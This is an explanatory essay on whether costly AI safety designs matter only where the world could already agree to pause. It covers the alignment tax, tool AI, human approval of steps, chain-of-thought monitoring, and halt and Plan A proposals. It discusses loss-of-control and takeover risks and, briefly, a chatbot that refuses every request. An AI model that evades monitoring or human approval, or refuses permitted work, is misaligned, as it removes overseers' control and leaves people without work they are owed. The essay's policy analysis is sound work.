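# Do costly safety designs for AI matter only if the world could already agree to pause?

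## What a costly safety design is, and who would have to pay for it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do more and more of the intellectual work people do. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of these systems as they become more capable, and the field of AI safety looks for ways to prevent that. Some of its methods cost almost nothing. Others are costly safety designs, which would probably make a system safer but would also make it slower, more expensive or less capable than one a careless rival could sell. For example, an AI that answers questions but cannot act on the answers has fewer ways to do damage, but it is worth less to a customer who wants the work done.

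Some critics doubt that research into costly safety designs is worth much, because they think only a regime strong enough to halt AI development could impose such designs. Whether they are right depends on what the designs cost and who would pay.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the extra money or time a safe AI system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want. The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

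If the tax is zero, the safe system does everything the unsafe one does, costs the same and is ready on the same day, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. If the tax is total, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, as with a chatbot that refuses every request. A developer then has to choose between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI. Most researchers expect real designs to fall somewhere between these extremes.

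Engineers who work on existing language models often measure something narrower. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, for example, a paper on the side effects of safety training, equates the tax with a drop in test scores, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) sets out in a formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after it. A model that falls from 82 points to 79 has a tax of 3. The measure is exact, but it leaves out money and time. A method that needs a year of extra work but doesn't lower the score has a tax of zero by this formula.

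Christiano described two responses to the alignment tax. Companies or governments can become willing to pay it, alone or by agreement. Or researchers can reduce it, either by improving easily aligned kinds of AI until they compete with the rest, or by lowering the tax on the kinds that already dominate. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is meant to reduce the tax. It adds synthetic data to a model's training material, needs no new algorithm or architecture, and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A low tax matters, according to the paper, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly.

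The two responses work together, because each reduction in cost leaves less for someone to pay. A safety design is costly if the amount left after those reductions is still large.

### Date, cost and performance

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a safe system can lose to an unsafe one. A system is date-competitive if its developer can build it as soon as rivals can build theirs, or not much later. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well.

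Harbour, a hypothetical developer, has a rival that will release an ordinary AI assistant in twelve months. Harbour is considering three safer versions. In the first, another AI checks every step of the work, which triples the running cost. The second handles only a narrow set of tasks. The third is a thorough redesign that matches the rival's system but takes half a year longer.

| System | Months until ready | Cost of attempting 100 tasks | Tasks completed out of 100 |
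|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's assistant | 12 | $100 | 90 |
| Harbour, checked | 12 | $300 | 90 |
| Harbour, narrow | 12 | $100 | 60 |
| Harbour, redesigned | 18 | $100 | 90 |

The checked version fails only on cost, the narrow version only on performance, and the redesigned version only on date.

Whether the checked or the narrow version is worse for customers depends on how much a completed task is worth to them, even though the tax on each design stays the same. If a completed task is worth $20, the rival's assistant yields $1,800 of value for $100, a gain of $1,700. The checked version gains $1,500 and the narrow one $1,100, so tripling the running cost reduces the gain less than losing a third of the tasks. If a completed task is worth only $2, the rival's assistant gains $80, the narrow version gains $20, and the checked version loses $120.

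Timing can matter more than all of this. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to cross some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A rival project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if that system arrives 100 days later. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy gradually, over decades, so the outcome depends almost entirely on price and quality, and the arrival date hardly matters.

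Harbour's checked version has a rough counterpart in practice. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

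### Two costly designs

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the most dangerous AI is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight. Generality is the ability to work across a wide range of subjects, including ones the system wasn't trained on, and high intelligence means matching human experts. Aguirre proposes building "tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but remains under human control and doesn't combine all three properties. For example, AlphaFold is expert only at predicting the shapes of proteins, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A general question-answering system with expert knowledge would also qualify if it only answered questions.

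Tool AI gives up the ability to work without supervision. A laboratory could use it to search the literature, design molecules and check calculations, but could not leave it to find a cure on its own. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and writes, "This is a real cost." But Aguirre also thinks that humanity "may lose surprisingly little", because millions of human experts with excellent tools could do most of what people want from AI. That is a judgement, and a company whose customers want unsupervised work would consider the loss larger.

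The design also takes more engineering than its simple definition suggests. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One answer is to build a system from separate parts whose work people can follow, which may well take more effort than training one enormous network.

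Another costly design keeps the generality and expertise but requires a person to approve every consequential step. The AI can read, plan and draft freely, but it needs approval before it sends money, deletes records or changes the software of a running service. The main loss is speed. An unsupervised system would finish a job of 200 steps, at five seconds each, in about 17 minutes. If 20 of those steps are consequential and each waits 15 minutes for approval, the job takes five hours longer, or roughly nineteen times as long in total. The developer or the customer must also pay the people who approve the steps.

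Approval protects people only if the reviewer understands the step and has time to refuse it, so a firm that reduces that cost by hurrying its reviewers also loses some of the safety. Aguirre describes executives who rely on AI advice that is good so often that they end up just clicking "yes, go ahead".

### Why a developer that pays alone may fall behind

Suppose Harbour sells its checked assistant and the rival changes nothing. Customers whose tasks are worth $2 leave at once. Harbour then has less revenue to spend on computing power and researchers, so its next model is later or weaker, and even customers willing to pay something for safety begin to leave. After a few rounds most people are using the rival's system, and Harbour's caution protects hardly anyone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both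 would be better off if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies and quoted an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, who argued that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built its safety policy around this reasoning. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures it expects to take regardless from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry and undertakes to follow where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The stated reason is that if one developer paused development to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest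 protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

A company that competes for customers stands to gain from this conclusion, and Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports another justification for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly measures or even pause, which gave it a reason not to make the finding.

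Companies do accept some competitive disadvantage on their own. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Of the three kinds of competitiveness, these measures mostly reduced Anthropic's date competitiveness. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The announcement came in the sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz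 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so Amodei evidently does not think one company's restraint is enough.

### Mandates, caps and pauses

Rivals escape a prisoner's dilemma through coordination, which means any arrangement, such as a law, a treaty or an agreement between firms, under which they all accept a burden that none would accept alone. Coordination on AI can take three forms that people often confuse, and Aguirre's plan includes an example of each.

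A design mandate allows developers to build AI only in a given way or with given properties. Under Aguirre's plan, a developer that wants to train a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence must first get a national authority to approve its safety and security plan. Before release, the developer must show, among other things, that people can control the system and that it has an off-switch nobody can remove. Systems strong in only two of the three traits face lighter duties, which gives developers a reason to build tools.

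A cap limits the amount of computation a model uses, whatever its design. Aguirre would allow at most 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it. In March 2025 Aguirre estimated that training leading models took between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the cap left room for models ten to a hundred times larger by that measure. A cap alone does not distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones, because it would allow a small agent with no off-switch but prohibit a gigantic model that only predicts the weather.

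A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a set time or until some condition is met. Aguirre's plan begins with one. The American government tells companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap, urges other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. A pause can therefore use the same number as a cap, but its purpose is to suspend progress until something happens, whereas a cap can stand for years as an ordinary regulation while companies improve their products beneath it. Fudan University has published an account of another proposal, in which leading laboratories in several countries would all suspend work under the same conditions, subject to effective verification. According to that account, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

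Each rule would distribute the cost differently. If a mandate requires a second AI to check every step, Harbour and its rival both spend $300 on 100 tasks, and Harbour no longer loses customers to a cheaper competitor. Customers bear much of the cost, because they pay higher prices or, if a task is worth only $2 to them, go without. Under a cap, both companies can keep selling unchecked assistants as long as their models stay below the limit, and the company with more computing power gives up more. Under a pause, both can keep selling what they already have, and the losses fall on investors who paid for the next model and everyone who would have used it.

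## The objection: a world that can impose a costly design can also stop

Under a design mandate, a cap or a pause, rivals accept a loss together. Some critics therefore see no reason for a world that can manage a costly design mandate to settle for one. If the United States and China could agree to build only slow, closely supervised AI, the critics argue, they could also agree to stop building more capable AI for a while, which would be safer. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

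1. Rivals adopt a costly design only under strong coordination, because a developer that adopts it alone falls behind.
2. A world capable of coordination that strong could pause AI development instead.
3. A pause is at least as safe as the costly design.
4. So costly designs add little safety, because they come into use only in worlds that already have an option at least as good.

Each of the main replies rejects a different step.

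| Reply | What the reply denies |
|---|---|
| A front-runner with a lead, or one country with a law, can pay for some safety | Premise 1: only strong coordination gets costly designs adopted |
| Governments may accept a design mandate long before they would accept a halt | Premise 2: a world that can impose a design can also pause |
| A pause needs something to end it | Premise 3: a pause is at least as safe, once people ask what happens afterwards |
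| Research into costly designs may make agreement likelier | An unstated assumption: the amount of coordination doesn't depend on the research |

The critics also assume that a world able to pause would do so. A government that could stop AI development might still prefer to continue it under supervision and keep most of the benefits. A good safety design would then reduce risk even though a pause was possible.

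### When a design matters by itself

Let $t$ be the cost of a safe design and $s$ the tolerated cost, which is the largest safety cost that a given world can get its developers to bear. Let $h$ be the value of $s$ at which a halt becomes possible. Developers adopt the design if $t \le s$, and the world can halt if $s \ge h$. The design therefore matters by itself only if

$$t \le s < h.$$

If $s$ is below $t$, nobody uses the design. If $s$ is $h$ or more, the world could have halted instead.

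Suppose a forecaster measures costs on a scale from 0 to 100 and thinks the highest cost the world would tolerate is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. A design costs 30, and a halt becomes possible if the world would tolerate a cost of 40. Then there is a 30% chance that the world would accept neither, a 60% chance that it could halt, and a 10% chance that it would accept the design but could not halt. If a halt becomes possible only at 90, that last chance rises to 60%.

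Critics who raise this objection think $s$ rarely falls between $t$ and $h$, and they could be right for either of two reasons. $t$ and $h$ could be close together, as in the first example. Or they could be far apart, but $s$ could move quickly from below $t$ to above $h$. For example, the public might ignore the danger until a disaster and then demand a complete stop, so that the tolerated cost would jump from nearly 0 to nearly 100.

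### Two meanings of coordination

How close $t$ and $h$ are depends on what the critics mean by coordination. They could mean willingness to bear a cost, or enforcement capacity, the ability to detect and stop rule-breakers.

If "can" means "is willing to", a halt is the most demanding rule, because it gives up every gain from more capable AI while a costly design gives up only some. In the previous section's example of Harbour, a hypothetical developer, customers who value a completed task at $20 gain $1,700 from every 100 tasks they give the rival's new assistant, $1,500 with Harbour's checked version and $1,100 with its narrow one. If an older assistant, which a halt would leave on sale, gains them $900, a halt costs them $800, compared with $200 for the checked version and $600 for the narrow one.

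If the older assistant gained them $1,200, a halt would cost only $500, which is less than the narrow version costs. But then customers would prefer the older assistant, and nobody would build the narrow one. Any design worth building costs less than a halt, so on this reading $t$ is always below $h$. The difference probably grows with time, because developers could keep improving a safe design, while a halt lasting decades would rule out every later improvement. But people may resist a halt less than these sums suggest, since giving up a benefit they have never had is easier than losing one they use every day.

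If coordination means enforcement capacity, a halt may be easier to enforce than a design mandate. An inspector who finds an enormous training run during a halt has found a violation, but under a design mandate the inspector must also work out what kind of system the run will produce. Defenders of pausing add that a pause stops development well short of the danger, so a small or ambiguous violation does little harm. Makers of tool AI would be working closer to the danger, and a modest change could turn their product into an autonomous agent.

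If a halt needs no more enforcement capacity than a design mandate, every world that could enforce the mandate could also enforce a halt. The objection is then strong wherever enforcement is the main obstacle. Two governments might fear AI enough to give up most of its benefits, but each expect the other to cheat. Safe designs that preserved more of the benefits would do little for them, because they are already willing to give those benefits up. The objection is weak when two governments have excellent inspectors but voters who refuse to give up new medicines. Those voters could accept a design that still delivers most of the medicines, but not a halt.

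Some people think the critics' opponents exaggerate how hard a halt would be on either reading. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem*, questions the common belief that it is incredibly hard to coordinate on not building more dangerous AI. Grace points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If an agreement depends mainly on a few people who already fear the outcome, $h$ is lower than most people assume, and the range in which the world could adopt the design but not halt is narrower.

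### Earlier versions of the idea

People have linked costly designs to global agreement for several years. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai compared five "success stories", accounts of how AI safety research might lead to a good future. Dai rated each on several points, including whether the safe AI needs to be more capable than its rivals, whether the story still works if safety measures make the AI less capable, and whether the story assumes strong global coordination.

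| Success story | What the AI does | Capability lead it needs | Tolerates a capability loss | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it by human values | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal tool | Performs one decisive but limited act, then waits for instructions | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible contender | Follows its users' wishes while competing with other AIs | None | No | No |
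| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves technical problems while world powers limit AI | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Helps a project that is ahead to extend its lead | Low | Some | No |

Dai's ratings suggest that a safe AI can succeed despite being less capable than its rivals only if its makers have a large lead, as with the sovereign singleton and the pivotal tool, or the rivals have agreed to hold back. The corrigible contender has neither advantage, so it can't give up any capability. Premise 1 of the objection is therefore too strong, because a big enough lead can also make a costly design workable.

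The quality-of-life improver is the story closest to the objection. World powers agree to limit AI development or deployment, which gives researchers time to learn how to build something both very safe and highly capable. In the meantime, people use limited, relatively safe AI that need not be the best available. The agreement is mainly what prevents disaster, while the costly design makes life better during the wait and may make the wait easier to accept.

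Dai credited the story to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who was less sure that it required an agreement. Shah thought the world might not need very strong coordination if norm-following AI proved as competitive as the alternatives, but would need it if dangerous AI proved really easy to build. In the symbols above, Shah was uncertain about $t$, and the objection is irrelevant if $t$ is small enough.

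In a forum exchange around 2018 about safety research in general, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that strong global coordination was both necessary and sufficient for a good outcome, while technical safety work was plausibly neither. He thought coordination was necessary because existing institutions might not cope with superintelligent actors, even if engineers knew how to make them safe.

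The other participant replied that coordination without a technical solution would not be enough, because it was not realistic to aim for a world that decides never to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The participant added that never building it would waste so much potential that it would count as an existential catastrophe. Krueger accepted that such an agreement was a long shot but did not think it entirely unrealistic, and suggested that a world that managed it could treat "never build AGI" as a backup plan while researchers solved technical safety.

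Krueger's suggestion contains premise 2, since it assumes that a sufficiently coordinated world can simply stop. But Krueger's halt lets the world wait safely while the research continues, so the suggestion gives no reason to stop the research. The other participant concluded instead that coordination and technical progress make each other easier, and thought technical work was the easier way to reduce risk. That participant relied partly on Yudkowsky, who had argued that a careful project could not gain a long enough lead without implausibly perfect worldwide surveillance. Yudkowsky now argues for a worldwide halt.

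### The case for halting

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which could take decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

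The coalition would prohibit any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and would have to approve and monitor any run of more than 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already available when the MIRI researchers wrote, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one as large as DeepSeek-R1.

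The plan starts from the roughly 10% chance that many experts give to AI causing human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk, and that a halt has to be worldwide. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

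The 10% figure is a reason to do something drastic, but it does not by itself favour a halt over a costly design. A design that reduced the risk from 10% to 0.01% would satisfy most people who find 10% unacceptable. Scher and colleagues reject this route because they think no such design exists. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A regulator could require developers to use an approved design, but nobody would know which designs to approve. This argument is the strongest support for premise 3, and it depends on how hard alignment is.

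They also think governments would notice the danger too late. Researchers can't reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, and once someone has trained such a system, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. That would require more invasive measures, so they want to stop earlier.

Limits on computing power would not be enough to halt progress, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without anyone's approval. The treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which its designers say is normally a bad idea. Restricting research makes a halt harder to enforce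 than a simple limit on the size of training runs, which weakens the claim that a halt is the easier rule to enforce.

A worldwide halt and a design mandate overlap in practice. A mandate that nobody can yet satisfy is in effect a halt on the systems it covers, and a halt can exempt some systems. The MIRI treaty makes exceptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars, and Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* leaves room for tool AI and even for general systems at human level. The 2026 conference version of the treaty paper cites a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

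Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. In the second scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development everywhere. In the third, governments mostly leave companies alone, and in the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher conclude that every scenario except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. But none of the other three centres on a worldwide mandate for safer designs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a halt would be better than such a mandate.

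*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 essay, gives a reason to prefer the halt. According to the essay, Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. Google's April 2025 safety plan, by contrast, fails if any of at least eight conditions does not hold. If eight conditions each had a 90% chance of holding, independently, all of them would hold only 43% of the time.

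A plan based on a costly design has a similar weakness. Governments must agree to it, the design must work, and officials must be able to tell whether a given system meets the standard. A halt needs agreement and enforcement, but it can begin before anyone knows how to build safe AI. As the essay notes in a footnote, though, the number of conditions is only a rough guide, because what matters is the chance that all of them hold. A halt that depended on a single condition with a 20% chance of being met would be less likely to succeed than the eight-condition plan.

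Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider another compromise in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Countries would ban private development and build advanced AI together in one careful institute. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the institute would not know how to build it safely either, just as a committee of alchemists could not turn lead into gold. They support building smarter-than-human AI eventually, and would invest in enhancing human intelligence in the meantime.

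Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the officials who would run the institute. Those officials might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades while enthusiastic scientists promised cures for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the officials to the operators at Chernobyl, who went ahead with a disastrous safety test in 1986 after three failed attempts, and to the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger that year after three delays. They suggest people find a fourth postponement too embarrassing.

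The same pressure would affect regulators who approved designs under a mandate, so the argument supports premise 3. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose two accidents that ended in disaster, so the accidents are weak evidence of how often the pressure prevails. Officials in charge of a halt would also face pressure, because companies and patients would ask them every year to lift it. They would have one advantage, since they could refuse every proposal under a single rule instead of judging each on its merits.

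Other writers deny premise 3 because they think a halt would itself be dangerous. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their treaty, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled an aligned superintelligence might gain power that nobody could challenge. They think as few as one to ten people might have that control.

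The objection depends on how a worldwide pause compares with a worldwide design mandate. If both require the same monitoring of computing power and the same penalties, the fear of tyranny is an equally strong reason against both and doesn't undermine premise 3. That fear is a reason to prefer the mandate only if the mandate needs weaker institutions than the pause.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They believe it would appear if world leaders understood the danger, in which case the cost the world accepts for safety would jump suddenly. But they also propose introducing the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding steps as political will grows. If the world does move in stages, it will spend some years willing to accept some cost for safety but not yet able to halt, and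 developers could adopt a moderately costly design in those years.

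## The first reply: requiring a design is politically easier than halting

Critics think that few worlds would accept a costly safety design but not a halt. The first reply is that such worlds are common, because a government might require a safer kind of AI years before it would forbid more capable AI, and many governments might never forbid it.

### What a mandate leaves in place

People give up less under a design mandate than under a halt. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, compares safety costs to seat belts and airbags. Both make a car more expensive, and no company can build a safe car without spending money on safety. Drivers pay the higher price because they still get a car. They would hardly have accepted a ban on new cars that lasted until engineers had made crashes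 harmless.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of mandates, because a halt would leave existing AI in use. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its mid-2026 abilities, it would change the world over some 20 years about as much as the internet did.

The difference between the two rules would matter more to companies than to customers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes how approval could work inside one country. AI companies keep competing and keep their trade secrets, but before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company gives an independent regulator a safety case, a detailed argument, with evidence, that the step is safe. The regulator can refuse, but it doesn't build AI itself, much as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without making any. Each company can still hope to win the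 competition, so its investors have a reason to keep funding it, whereas under an open-ended halt it would have no approval to apply for.

Carlsmith thinks regimes are less likely to be adopted if they lack a serious plan for approving further development or for allowing harmless uses in the meantime. This is a personal impression, and Carlsmith adds in a footnote that it isn't obvious.

A mandate can also create its own supporters. Harbour, the hypothetical developer, has already built an assistant whose work a second AI checks, and it loses customers to a cheaper rival. A rule requiring such checks would give Harbour a head start, because its rival would still have to develop a checker. Harbour would therefore lobby for the rule. It would have no such reason to lobby for a halt, which would strand its investment along with everyone else's. But Harbour might push for its own version of checking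 even if another version were safer.

Governments can also introduce a mandate in pieces. Kokotajlo's list of early measures includes protection for whistleblowers, chip tracking, and a requirement that companies use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Measures like these need no treaty, and each is modest enough that a legislature could pass it in an ordinary year.

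This reply assumes that the required design keeps most of the benefits of AI. Carlsmith guesses that the sacrifices in Aguirre's tool AI will hurt more than Aguirre hopes. The more benefits a design loses, the closer the political difficulty of requiring it comes to that of a halt.

### Karnofsky's case for conditions

Some people who would prefer a halt still campaign for something weaker. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if people developed the technology soon and on its course at the time. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause general improvements in AI capabilities, the building of more specialised hardware and the relevant research on algorithms. The pause would end only when scientists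 could show how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it might start again soon afterwards.

But most people did not share these views, and Karnofsky sorted them into three groups. Some thought the risks far-fetched or remote. Others thought them real but expected researchers to solve them in time, partly by studying more advanced systems. The rest thought them real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought all three groups should be able to support a responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to stop if its models reach a specified level of danger before it has the protections the policy requires.

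A sceptic can accept a conditional halt because they expect it to cost little. Suppose halting would cost a company $10 billion, and a rule requires it to halt only if tests show that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A manager who thinks there is a 2% chance of that result expects the rule to cost $200 million. A scientist who puts the chance at 80% expects the rule to provide most of the protection of an immediate halt. Both can support the rule because they disagree only about what the tests will show.

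Such an agreement is weakest when test results trigger it. The manager signed because the rule seemed unlikely to apply, and has every reason to reopen the question once it does. Anthropic has already loosened its policy somewhat, and no longer promises to contain the risks of its own models regardless of what its rivals do. Karnofsky never thought voluntary policies were enough, and expected governments to need stricter rules than companies chose for themselves. Still, Anthropic's change is a warning that companies may find it easy to revise a condition they readily accepted.

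Karnofsky also feared a badly made pause. If the government stopped large training runs but not algorithm research or chip production, AI could advance extremely fast once the pause ended. Karnofsky tentatively thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. Karnofsky also thought, again tentatively, that a pause by executive order would be bad, since the next president might well cancel it. Karnofsky had a personal stake through marriage to the president of Anthropic, which brought a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

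### Plan A and Plan S

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, compares a regulated slowdown with a near-total halt in more detail than any earlier work. It recommends the slowdown, which it calls Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China let existing companies keep training and selling AI in data centres that both countries can inspect. The two governments cap the AI's capability and raise the cap together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts at almost everything. Researchers then use that AI to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

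Plan A is mostly a cap in the sense used here, with some design rules attached. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that regulators would ban the most obviously dangerous research practices and leave private companies to solve the alignment problem, without forcing them all to use the same method.

Plan S, which the group describes more briefly, is a near-total pause of unspecified length. All major countries ban AI research, and computer scientists come to regard it the way biologists regard human cloning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group prefers Plan A for political reasons, because an agreement like Plan S would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. The group is not very confident in these reasons, since one member wrote in the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan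 S "might even be better than Plan A".

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do | Train and sell AI below a rising ceiling | Keep selling what they have, with little or no new research |
| Economic growth | About 85% a year by 2032–33 | Much slower |
| What threatens the agreement | Disputes over limits; a faster race if it collapses, because chips have multiplied | Frustration at lost growth; changes of government over a long wait |
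| Position of a covert project | Has to catch legal projects that keep improving | Has to pass legal projects that are standing still |

Plan A is politically easier than a halt mainly because it allows growth. In the scenario, nations hold growth to one doubling of the economy a year, and the American government pays every citizen a share of the proceeds. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, reports a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and suggests that it would ease political risks that Plan S would leave in place. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, tells technology enthusiasts who hope for a cure for cancer by 2050 that Plan A offers one by 2035. He argues that powerful AI would create so large a surplus that everyone could be content with a slower route to it.

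The argument depends on the growth forecast. The reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60% a year, but critics such as Séb Krier think even 50% in 2032 is unlikely. If growth were only 5%, Plan A would still produce more of it than Plan S, but the gains would be too small to win over many opponents.

On stability, Alexander points to the record of arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the last of them expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement would probably collapse within a few decades, governments should finish what they want to do with it before then. Under Plan S, they would have no deadline and would have achieved less by the time the agreement collapsed.

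Plan A would be fragile too. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of roughly a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. A collapse would also do more harm than it would under Plan S, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Companies would keep adding chips throughout the agreement, so a race that began after a collapse would start with far more computing power. Davidson estimates that AI systems would then improve one another about 25 times faster if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

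Plan A answers that each side could destroy the other's new data centres. Davidson replies that a delay of a few days could be fatal, and that a cheat might copy its AI elsewhere before the attack. The reviewer is less worried, because by then researchers would know more about alignment, which would make a fast race less dangerous than it would be today. On these estimates, Plan A is the easier of the two agreements to keep, but its collapse would do more harm.

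Plan A has the clearer advantage on covert projects. If all legal projects stopped while a covert project with 1.5% of the leaders' computing power kept making its methods about three times as efficient each year, the covert project would catch up in about four years. Alexander uses the same 1.5% for the share of chips that a cheating government might hide under Plan A. There the legal projects keep advancing, and the AI Futures Project calculates that this government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group puts the chance of a covert project succeeding in its scenario at less than 10%, according to a passage that a reader quotes on its blog.

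Plan S defends against the hidden project by slowing the research itself. The scenario assumes that the ban makes progress at least ten times slower, so the hidden project would need at least 40 years to catch up instead of four. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would slow research that much, and expects it to take massive, intrusive surveillance by AI, with constant quarrels over where legitimate research ends. It would be much harder to persuade voters to accept that surveillance than to accept the ban.

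None of this proves that real governments would find Plan A easier. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario gives America extra foresight and lets it make only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. Friedman objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on.

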